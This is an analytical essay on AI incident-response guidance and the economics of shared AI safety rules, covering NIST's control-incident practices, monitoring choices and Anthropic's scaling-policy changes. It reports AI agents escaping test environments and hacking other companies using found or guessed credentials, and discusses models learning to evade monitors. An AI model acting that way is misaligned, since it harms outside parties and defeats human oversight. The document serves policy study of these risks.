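On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on preventing and handling such incidents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new official term for AI in general, so the advice isn't limited to machines that outperform people.

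The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. The incident need not harm an outsider or involve hacking. For example, an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. Suppose an agent on a routine research task breaks into another company's database. If it did so on its own, the break-in is a control incident, but if it followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies treat the break-in as instructed. The distinction helps investigators separate a model that strays from its task from one that obeys the wrong person. But the database's owner suffers the same harm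 either way, and TechRadar's contributor calls the exclusion of such attacks a blind spot.

A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, an agent might find an open route to the internet just before its test ends. Near-misses could ease the problem of the 65 disasters, because they probably happen far more often and researchers could count them sooner. But they are still a surrogate outcome, so a practice could prevent many small lapses and fail against the rare agent that causes serious damage.

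The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies don't grade the evidence for the practices. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on the experience of NIST's AI centre testing frontier models. Members of a NIST consortium's task group also gave feedback. In GRADE's terms, this is mostly indirect evidence and expert experience.

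The indirectness matters because advice that works well against human hackers may work less well against an AI agent. An agent starts out inside the developer's own systems, and the developer has usually given it tools and passwords. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May had already warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services.

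### Which practices need evidence

Most of the ten practices combine a plain duty with more debatable advice on how to carry it out. The table separates the two. Its sources are the agencies' document and, for the later stages, the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The classification is inferred from the conditions for good practice statements, and the agencies have not endorsed it.

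| Stage and practice | Plainly right | Needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare:** 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give an agent only the access that its task requires | How well different kinds of isolation hold, and how much they slow useful work |
| **Prepare:** 2. Build organizational and personnel response readiness | Give outsiders a way to report an incident | Whether drills and outside auditors reduce harm |
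| **Detect:** 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Monitor agents that could reach outside systems | Which mix of people, ordinary software and AI monitors works best |
| **Detect:** 4. Validate and secure monitors | Stop agents from altering the logs | Whether monitors that pass a mock attack also catch real escapes |
| **Respond:** 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Keep records of what the agent did | How much to keep, and whether a model from another family is a better checker |
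| **Respond:** 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop an agent that is attacking someone | When to pause similar agents automatically |
| **Recover:** 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Close the known gap first | How to correct a model without making its later misbehaviour harder to detect |
| **Report:** 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell victims promptly | How much technical detail helps them |
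| **Report:** 9. Notify government | Make the reports that the law requires | Whether voluntary reports of near-misses prevent later incidents |
| **Report:** 10. Share information publicly | Don't mislead the public about an incident | What to publish, and when, without helping attackers |

Telling victims comes closest to being a good practice statement as a whole. A company that has broken into someone's computer can't reasonably keep quiet about it, and the owner may need to change passwords or warn customers. The 84-day delay in Australia suggests that developers need the reminder. But "promptly" is too vague to act on, and a fixed deadline would need a reason. A very short deadline might force companies to send confused reports before they knew what had happened.

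Limiting an agent's access also passes easily, because the opposite advice would be to give it passwords for systems it has no reason to use. But the practice also includes more demanding measures, such as using fresh computing infrastructure for each task and allowing connections only to approved addresses. The agencies qualify both with "where possible". A coding agent may need to download software from hundreds of sites, and a developer could reasonably want to know how much protection a strict list of approved addresses adds before accepting the delay.

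One item under the same practice fails the condition that advice be specific. It advises developers to "abide by good engineering practices" to prevent agents from exploiting poor security. This is uncontroversial, but a company can't tell from it what to do differently. The agencies cite more detailed guidance, which contains the advice a panel would have to assess.

#### People and AI as monitors

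Evidence is most urgently needed on the choice of monitor. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in test environments. Painter attributed this to the volume of data. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone, and experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

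Having people check an AI monitor's alarms may not leave them with a manageable job. Suppose a company runs a million tests, of which 100 involve an escape. The monitor catches 95 of the escapes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other tests. People have about 10,100 alarms to check, and fewer than 1 in 100 is real. They may start to dismiss alarms without looking properly. If the company makes the monitor less sensitive, people get fewer alarms but the monitor misses more escapes.

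Companies could compare AI and human monitoring without waiting for a disaster. They could plant forbidden actions in recorded tests and assign the records at random to an AI monitor, a human team or both. They would then measure how many planted actions each found, how long each took and how many harmless tests each flagged. This would give fairly direct evidence about detection, though real agents' actions might be better hidden than the planted ones.

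A similar experiment could help with the choice of auditors. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Specialist researchers may understand models better, while security firms may know more about networks. Both could look for flaws deliberately planted in the same test environment. For now, a panel has good reason to say that someone competent should check a company's containment, but little evidence about who does it best.

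#### Restarting after an incident

Developers should obviously fix a known gap before they restart an agent, but it is harder to tell whether the fix worked. The agencies suggest, for example, replaying the actions that led to the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught them. This should reveal a fix that plainly fails. But AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, and the workshop participants warned that this makes incidents hard to reproduce. An agent that finds the old route blocked may also look for another, so even if the controls catch the replayed actions, that is weak evidence that the environment is secure.

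The advice on *training-safe recovery* is even less certain. After an incident during training, developers should recover without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a company punishes a model every time a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the forbidden action, or only to evade the monitor. The goal is sound, but anyone who recommends a particular training method needs experiments showing which of these happens.

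These distinctions could have legal consequences. The National Law Review article argues that the voluntary practices are likely to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A court that treated the whole document as one benchmark might blame a company as much for choosing an unproven way to retrain a model as for hiding a break-in.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from 2 November, lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency also plans to update its main incident guidance, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, which is a good reason to prepare automatic shutdowns now, even while researchers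 are still working out the best trigger for them.

### If catastrophe can justify any rule

Critics of precaution have a serious objection to relaxing the demand for evidence. If the imagined harm is large enough, almost any rule seems worthwhile. Suppose someone claims that a rule lowers the chance of a billion deaths by one in a million. That is 1,000 lives saved on average, which would justify a very expensive rule. But nobody can measure such a small change in a risk like this. The true figure could be a thousand times smaller, or the rule could make the disaster more likely.

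The same reasoning can support opposite rules. One person might ban a biology model because it could help someone start a pandemic, and another might order its immediate release because it could help researchers stop one. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a general rule of avoiding every possible harm would forbid every choice, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks that takes account of what the precautions cost.

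If a panel can't say how much an AI safety practice reduces the risk, it should give more weight to the practice's drawbacks and how easily developers could undo it, which it can often judge better. For example, if a company disconnects a hacking test from the internet when the test doesn't need a connection, and this turns out to be useless, the company has lost a few days of engineering work and can restore the connection in an afternoon. A ten-year ban on new models might have equally weak evidence behind it, but if the ban turned out to be a mistake, patients could have died waiting for treatments that the models would have helped to find, and lifting the ban wouldn't undo that harm.

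It also matters whether the risky action can be reversed. A company that holds back a model's weights can still publish them next year, but it can't retrieve them once strangers have copied them. That favours caution when the evidence is poor, provided the delay does little harm. A panel that recommends the delay should set a date to review the evidence and state what finding would make it withdraw the advice, because a temporary precaution could otherwise easily become permanent.

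This reply doesn't remove the difficulty. Companies know most about what a safety practice costs them, and they have an interest in exaggerating it. Fifty cheap rules can also be expensive together. The hardest problem is that some dangers may be preventable only by measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. A panel that weighs cost and reversibility would hesitate over those measures, possibly for too long.

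A panel in that position could still say that the danger is serious, estimate the measure's cost and explain how little anyone knows about whether it would work. How much to spend on such uncertain protection then depends partly on how much risk the public is willing to bear, which more research on the measure wouldn't settle.

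## What is gained when every developer adopts the same practice, and what it costs

If a developer disconnects its hacking tests from the internet, outsiders are safer whether or not its rivals do the same, so that protection is not a gain from uniformity. To find the gain from uniformity, a panel can ask whether the practice becomes more useful or cheaper at one company once the others adopt it.

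Suppose five developers each adopt a practice that prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, or $250 million in all. An auditor has to spend $10 million on staff and tools for each method before it can check it, so preparing to check five different methods would cost $50 million, compared with $10 million for one shared method. The $40 million saved is the gain from uniformity. It doesn't include the $250 million of prevented harm, because five different but equally good methods would have prevented the same amount.

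### Where the gain comes from

One benefit of a shared practice is comparable test results, which would inform outsiders and help developers make promises that depend on what other developers do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safety measures in certain situations, but only "as far as we can tell". It expects that it will often lack the information to know whether those situations apply.

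Companies can also share tools and auditors. O'Keefe and colleagues note that following a standard reduces trial and error, and that specialists in the standard can take their skills from one employer to the next. The market for auditors is still small. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that broader outside review of its risk reports isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. Ten companies that needed the same kind of review would offer reviewers a much more dependable income than one.

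Newcomers benefit from a clear minimum. A start-up with a dozen engineers would struggle to work out from twelve published policies how well it must guard its model weights, but it could follow a written list of requirements.

Finally, a common rule can protect careful developers from losing business to careless ones. This may be the largest gain. Comparing results requires the same test under the same conditions, but this protection doesn't require a shared method, because two companies that spend the same amount on different safeguards are at no disadvantage to each other. A panel that worries mainly about competition can therefore set how much protection developers must provide and let them choose how to provide it, which also lowers the risk of lock-in.

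### What a common rule costs

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what a common AI safety rule would cost developers, but the most demanding practices could be very expensive. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* suggests, as a reasonable maximum, that security strong enough to stop the best state-backed hackers would cost $10 billion to set up and another $10 billion a year, and would slow research by 75 percent. These are one writer's rough figures for a system that no company has built.

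Rules can also raise prices by limiting who may do the work. In a report for the US Federal Trade Commission on occupational licensing, Cox and Foster estimated that restrictions on dental auxiliaries, the staff who assist dentists, cost consumers about $700 million. A rule that only accredited firms may test AI models could likewise raise the price of testing if few firms were accredited.

Writing a shared rule also takes expert time. A committee of 30 specialists who each gave it a tenth of their time for three years would use up nine years of expert work. O'Keefe and colleagues support such committees but warn that AI safety researchers shouldn't reallocate their valuable time lightly. Writing a rule takes roughly the same work whether it covers five companies or five hundred, so a rule for a handful of developers has to achieve more at each of them to justify that work.

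A practice that costs every company the same amount burdens small companies more. A $20 million bill is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and it suggests that a company could write one safety analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 also spares smaller developers, but a company with little revenue could still release a very capable model. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would match the risk better, although the company would first have to pay for tests to show that it qualifies.

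### When competition blocks a worthwhile practice

Suppose a practice costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of causing a $10 billion accident by 0.5 percentage points. The expected saving to society is 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million a year, so the practice is worth its cost. But a developer that adopts it alone also loses $30 million in sales to rivals, perhaps because its models come out later or refuse more requests. These figures are invented, but they illustrate when a developer would adopt the practice voluntarily and when it would need outside pressure.

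Let

- *B* be the yearly harm the practice prevents, $50 million
- *c* be its cost, $20 million
- *s* be the sales a developer loses by adopting it alone, $30 million
- *h* be the share of the harm that the developer itself would bear, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business.

There are three conditions:

- Society gains if *B* > *c*.
- A developer gains by adopting the practice alone if *hB* > *c* + *s*.
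- A developer gains from a rule that everyone follows if *hB* > *c*, because nobody then loses sales to a less careful rival.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Harm it avoids (*hB*) | Result if it adopts alone | Result if all adopt | What gets the practice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | −$45 million | −$15 million | A law |
| 60% | $30 million | −$20 million | +$10 million | A voluntary common rule |
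| 100% | $50 million | $0 | +$30 million | A voluntary common rule, or possibly the developer's own choice |

If developers bear 10 percent of the harm, they would turn down the practice even if all their rivals agreed to it, so they will adopt it only if a law or something else makes them bear more of the harm. At 60 percent, each developer wants the practice provided the others adopt it too. The dividing line is 40 percent, where *hB* equals *c*.

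If a developer is so far ahead that caution would cost it only $5 million in sales, at 60 percent it gains $5 million by acting alone, and no rule is needed.

Rivals gain the $30 million in sales that the careful developer loses, so society as a whole does not lose it. But the extra business may also make an accident at those rivals more likely. If it raises their combined chance of a similar accident by 0.3 percentage points, the expected harm is $30 million. That cancels society's net benefit from the careful developer's effort, which was $50 million less the $20 million cost. A common rule prevents this, so uniformity benefits the public as well as the companies.

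Developers may also suffer from one another's accidents, since a disaster at one company could bring stricter regulation for all. Suppose each of five developers bears 10 percent of the harm from an accident at any of the five. If all adopt the practice, each saves $5 million on its own accidents and $20 million on its rivals'. This $25 million total exceeds the $20 million cost of adopting it, so a voluntary rule could work even though each developer bears only a small share of the harm it causes.

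Developers can still profit from cheating on a voluntary rule. In the 60 percent case, suppose one developer secretly drops the practice. It wins $30 million in sales and saves the $20 million cost, but bears $30 million more in expected harm, which leaves it $20 million a year better off. If its rivals find out and abandon the rule, it loses the $10 million a year it gained from everyone's cooperation. The gain from one year of undetected cheating therefore offsets the loss from two years without the rule.

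In *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, Gehrig and Jost (1995) used an economic model and found that suppliers have less incentive to set and enforce their own quality standards as monitoring becomes more expensive and as the group gets larger. The small number of leading AI developers helps, but monitoring them is difficult because outsiders can see very little of what they do.

Comparing results could also make competition worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that the danger could increase with more teams, more hostility between them, or better information about one another's capabilities. Their model assumes that finishing first is enormously valuable, so it may exaggerate the pressure on companies that sell similar products. Still, the result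 gives developers some reason to be more open about their safeguards than about their AI systems' newest abilities.

All of this depends on how much the practice reduces the chance of an accident, which nobody has measured well. If it cuts that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it costs $20 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a rule requiring it would make every developer waste money.

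### Leland's model of minimum quality

An unsafe product sometimes hurts the customers themselves, who would pay for a safer one if they could recognise it. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland (1979) showed that quality tends to deteriorate in markets where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't, and asked whether a minimum standard would help.

An invented example shows how the deterioration happens. Three companies each sell an AI service that handles medical records, and they differ in how well they protect the data:

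| Seller | Worth to a customer | Cost to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $100 | $70 |
| Ordinary | $60 | $45 |
| Careless | $20 | $10 |

Customers who can't tell the services apart will pay at most $60, the average worth of the three services. The careful seller can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves. The remaining two services are worth $40 on average, which is too little to cover the ordinary seller's costs, so it leaves too. Only the careless service remains, and it is worth $10 more than it costs to provide.

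A rule that bans the careless service raises the average to $80. The other two sellers can then stay in business, and their services are worth $45 more than they cost. If customers could judge quality for themselves, all three sellers would survive, and their services would be worth $55 more than they cost. The rule is much better than no rule, but it removes a cheap service that was worth its cost to somebody. Leland likewise concluded that minimum standards are generally not the ideal solution but improve welfare in a number of cases.

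He also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. A strict standard drives out cheaper competitors, so the remaining companies can charge more.

These results come from mathematical models, not observations of markets, and they depend on the models' assumptions. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. But when he assumed that suppliers' opportunity costs fall instead of rise, the model no longer showed that quality is generally too low. The blog Healthcare Economist reports that in Leland's model a professional group usually sets the standard too high or too low, and that certification would probably work better than licensing. Certification tells customers which sellers meet a standard but lets them buy from the others.

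Certification could help hospitals choose a safe service for their records. It would do much less to reduce the risk from biological weapons, because the victims aren't the customers. A buyer who knew exactly how much a model helped terrorists might still choose it because it was cheap and quick. Better information for customers therefore doesn't solve the problem in the $20 million example.

The difference also affects whether an industry's own standard is likely to be too strict or too lenient. In Leland's model, companies set the quality standard too high because that keeps out competitors. AI developers that bear only 10 percent of the harm have the opposite incentive, because even a sensible precaution costs them more than it saves them. The same standard could be too strict in some parts and too lenient in others. For example, large companies might support a standard that requires a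 compliance department too expensive for small rivals but sets lenient thresholds for releasing dangerous models.

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, argues that industry associations may play an important part in keeping quality high, and that economists should pay more attention to them. She notes that some European associations can limit entry, set quality standards and punish members that fall short. But the power to limit entry also lets an industry raise its prices, so a panel should ask whether a proposed rule reduces harm or mostly reduces the number of competitors.

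### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped that commitment for reasons much like those in the worked example. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

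Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the old promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might relax if rivals were careless, but for future models it now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

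In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, and the policy itself adds the argument about competition:

- *Competition.* If one developer paused and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
- *Unclear thresholds.* Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either.
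- *Feasibility.* Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company. RAND describes the highest level on its security scale as "currently not possible".
- *Politics.* Governments have put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and have acted slowly.

A common rule would directly address the first reason. It would do little about unclear thresholds, because companies that signed the same pledge would still disagree about whether a model had crossed them.

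Anthropic also reports that it adopted an earlier set of safeguards, called ASL-3, on its own and at reasonable cost. These safeguards, introduced in May 2025, include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In this case, a developer seems to have been able to act without waiting for its rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led development of the new policy, writes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the old policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

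An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, and they correspond fairly closely to the worked example.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead | Acting alone costs few sales |
| Every leading competitor has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary | Everyone pays for the practice, so nobody loses sales |
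| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add for a similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | The practice costs little more than it costs the rival |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix on competitors. It contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

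Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a result that is worse for all of them. Karnofsky, who is more pessimistic, doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and doesn't think it plausible that the other developers would all slow down in the same way. On his view, some companies would refuse a practice even if everyone else adopted it, so a voluntary rule couldn't make them adopt it, though a law might.

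Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, though, they would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

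In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the old commitments, and that breaking them makes it harder for AI companies to cooperate with one another and with governments. On the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and another points to the financial interests of the people who changed it. Karnofsky replies that he had always expected large revisions and has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

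The complaint about trust matters for all common rules. In the 60 percent case, a developer gains from the practice only if its rivals follow it too. A developer that has seen a prominent competitor abandon a public commitment has less reason to believe the next such commitment.

#### A delay without a common rule

When Anthropic dropped the pledge, one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down alone anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions). Scripps News' *Anthropic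 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

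Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A reputation for caution may be worth more to the company than the lost time, in which case acting alone hurts it less than Anthropic had feared. But a share price can move for many reasons, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how many sales the company will lose over the following year. A six-week delay is also much easier to bear than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required.

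Amodei's essay shows he still wants common rules. He called for mandatory outside testing and for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The second proposal resembles the commitment his company had dropped in February, but it would apply to every developer.

### Whether standards move the leaders

Peter Cihon, who wrote a 2019 report on AI standards, told O'Keefe and colleagues that it is hard for standards to influence the leading companies. Those companies usually develop a practice first, so by the time a committee has agreed on a standard, they are already doing what it requires. Cihon thinks this problem can be overcome and suggests that a standards body devoted to AI safety might help.

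He presents this as his own view, without data, and notes that the effect of taking part in standard-setting is hard to measure. The history of safety policies fits his account fairly well. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to Williams and Freund. Governments in California, New York and the EU then began to require such documents. Anthropic already had a policy, so on that point at least, the laws required little new of it.

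A standard can still affect a leader indirectly. In the worked example, a developer loses $30 million a year in sales because it follows the practice alone. If a rule made its rivals adopt the practice too, the developer could win those sales back and spend some of the money on further precautions. But if the next precaution isn't in the rule, the leader will again lose sales by adopting it alone. To keep the leaders improving, the panel would have to raise the minimum regularly.

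Some economic models of two competing firms give a more optimistic result. When a minimum standard forces the worse firm to improve, the better one improves too so that its product still stands out. This happens only if customers can see the difference and care about it. They may notice when a chatbot gives more reliable medical advice, but they are unlikely to notice when its developer guards the model weights more carefully.

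A panel could also require something that no developer does yet, such as the human uplift trials missing for nine companies' flagship models. This would make even the leading developers change their practices, but the panel would have much less experience to draw on when estimating the costs and deciding how to run the trials.

### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

Cihon's limitation matters less if careless developers could avoid most accidents by copying what careful ones already do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, supports this view. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, governments and universities. It states that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have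 stronger incentives to use them.

That claim appears in the executive summary, which doesn't list the incidents or explain how the contributors judged them preventable, so it is expert opinion. It is also subject to hindsight, because after an accident people can nearly always name a precaution that would have stopped it. Showing that the accident was preventable in a useful sense would also require evidence that the developer could have known in advance that the precaution was worth taking.

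Bengio and colleagues published their report in July, before companies disclosed most of the break-ins of 2026, so those cases are a rough check on the claim. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration for letting its model reach the internet and hack another company. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, one by guessing passwords and two by using passwords and other credentials it found in a public repository. Better isolation of the test machines, an old technique, would probably have prevented all of these break-ins. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a less clear case, because they used stolen credentials together with a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

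The claim is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe the science on AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and they see the main remaining problems as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. On biological and chemical misuse, they report that companies release models whose safeguards people can consistently get around. Requiring every developer to copy those safeguards would spread a weak defence.

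Even if existing methods could have prevented an incident, a common rule might not have. When a developer skips a precaution it knows would help because of competition, a rule can remove that excuse. But competition doesn't explain a machine that someone left connected to the internet by accident. Anthropic's instructions to its models already described an offline simulation, so a standard that only required offline testing would have required what the company believed it was already doing. A standard that also required someone to check the connection before each test would have been more likely to prevent the break-ins.

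## Fixing a practice too early or too precisely

A rule requiring developers to check a test machine's connection before each run could stay useful for decades, because a machine left online by mistake will always be a danger, but a rule that names the test to run might be out of date within two years. Shared rules have three drawbacks that tend to grow with time: developers can get stuck with an inferior practice, nobody learns how the alternatives would have worked, and a hidden flaw can reach every company at once. Very precise wording usually makes all three worse.

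### How an industry gets stuck

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a shared standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one is available. This can happen if companies have incomplete information, but not if they want the same thing and know everything about one another.

Suppose two developers use the same old safety test, and a better one appears. If both switch, each gains $2 million. If only one switches, each loses $6 million because nobody can compare their results. Switching back would be too expensive.

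Suppose first that each developer knows the other's figures:

1. If the first developer moves, the second can follow and gain $2 million, or stay behind and lose $6 million.
2. The second will therefore follow.
3. The first can foresee this, so it moves, and both end up with the better test.

Now suppose neither knows what the other wants. Each thinks there is an even chance that the other would have to rebuild its tools and would lose $10 million by moving. A developer in that position would rather stay behind and lose $6 million. A developer that moves first therefore has an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $4 million ($2 million less $6 million), an average loss of $1 million. Waiting is safer because a developer can still follow if the other moves. So both wait, and the old test stays in use even though both would like to replace it, an outcome economists call *excess inertia*.

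In this case a conversation would be enough. Each developer could say it would move if the other did, and neither has a reason to lie. Talking helps less when they want different things. If one would gain $5 million from a joint move and the other would lose $3 million, they would be $2 million better off in total. The reluctant developer would follow if the other moved first, because being left behind would cost it more than following. But it can prevent the move by pretending it would never follow.

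*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a gradual move to a new standard, in which the first companies to switch bear most of the temporary disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. The model can also produce the opposite problem, *excess momentum*, in which an industry switches too readily and strands those who still rely on the old standard. For example, a developer with five years of results on an old test could lose the use of them when its rivals switch to a new one.

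A binding rule can help with excess inertia, because a regulator can set a date for all developers to switch to a new test. But if the regulator is slow, developers have to keep using the old test even after they all agree that it is worse.

Economists disagree about how often industries get stuck with an inferior standard. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists kept it because everyone had learned it, although the later Dvorak layout was faster. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) replies that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. A favourable US Navy study was badly controlled and probably involved Dvorak himself, and a government study in 1956 found that retraining typists wasn't worthwhile. If so, QWERTY survived because switching would have cost more than it was worth.

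A panel that suspects lock-in should therefore be able to name the better practice and show that its benefits justify switching. Sceptics also point out that the owner of a much better product can make money by helping customers switch. This incentive is probably weaker for AI safety, because the people a better biology test would protect aren't the ones who buy it.

### What waiting is worth

A regulator that requires one method today may give up the chance to choose a better one next year. The loss is greatest when the choice is hard to reverse.

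Suppose that an established safeguard prevents $40 million of harm a year. A new one will prevent either $80 million or $10 million a year, with equal probability, so it prevents $45 million on average. A year of use would show which figure is correct. If the regulator sets no rule for that year, only some developers adopt a safeguard, and this prevents $20 million of harm in total.

| Decision | Expected harm prevented over ten years |
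|---|---|
| Require the established safeguard for all ten years | $400 million |
| Require the new safeguard for all ten years | $450 million |
| Wait a year, then require whichever is better | $560 million |
| Require the new safeguard now and replace it for free if it disappoints | $585 million |

After a year of waiting, the regulator has an even chance of choosing a safeguard that prevents $80 million in harm a year and an even chance of falling back on the one that prevents $40 million. That averages $60 million a year, or $540 million over the remaining nine years. Adding $20 million from the first year brings the total to $560 million, which is $110 million more than the better of the two permanent rules would prevent. Economists call this gain *option value*.

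Acting at once is an even better choice if the regulator can easily change the rule later. The regulator would need to replace the new safeguard half the time, so waiting becomes the better choice only if a replacement costs more than $50 million. The cost of changing a rule usually rises the longer it stays in force, because developers may have built their products around the safeguard and auditors may have trained their staff in it.

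Waiting helps only if somebody records how the safeguards perform. Otherwise the regulator would choose the new safeguard a year later with the same odds and prevent $425 million of harm, less than it would have prevented by requiring that safeguard from the start. The example also assumes that nothing terrible happens during the year. If the lack of a rule would cause more than $110 million of extra harm, the regulator shouldn't wait.

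### One flaw in every company

If five developers all use the same filter, an attacker who gets past it at one developer can do so at all five. Suppose any filter has a 10 percent chance of missing a new kind of attack, and different filters fail independently.

| | Five different filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers whose filter fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all five fail | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
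| Chance that at least one fails | 41% | 10% |

Which arrangement is safer depends on how the harm happens. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model to provide it, so the last row matters most and the shared filter is better. If hospitals rely on several companies' models and can switch when one fails, the middle row matters most, and the different filters are far better.

Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble the hospital case if developers share what they find. A company whose test reveals a new danger can warn the other four, but if all five use the same test and it misses the danger, nobody will know to give a warning. A panel could therefore require one common test, so that outsiders can compare results, and ask each developer to add a test of its own.

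Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Each customer had a sensible reason to choose a well-regarded product, but because so many chose the same one, a single mistake did much more damage.

### Antibiotics within four hours

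American hospitals have worked under a rule that was too precise. In the early 2000s, Medicare and the main hospital accreditor began to score them on how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Observational studies supported this target. In a large study of Medicare patients, Peter Houck and colleagues (2004) reported that 11.6 percent of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7 percent of those treated later.

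Doctors often can't tell within four hours whether someone has pneumonia. Heart failure can also cause breathlessness and a cloudy chest X-ray. A doctor who waited for a clear diagnosis could miss the deadline, but the score didn't penalise a doctor who gave antibiotics to a patient without pneumonia.

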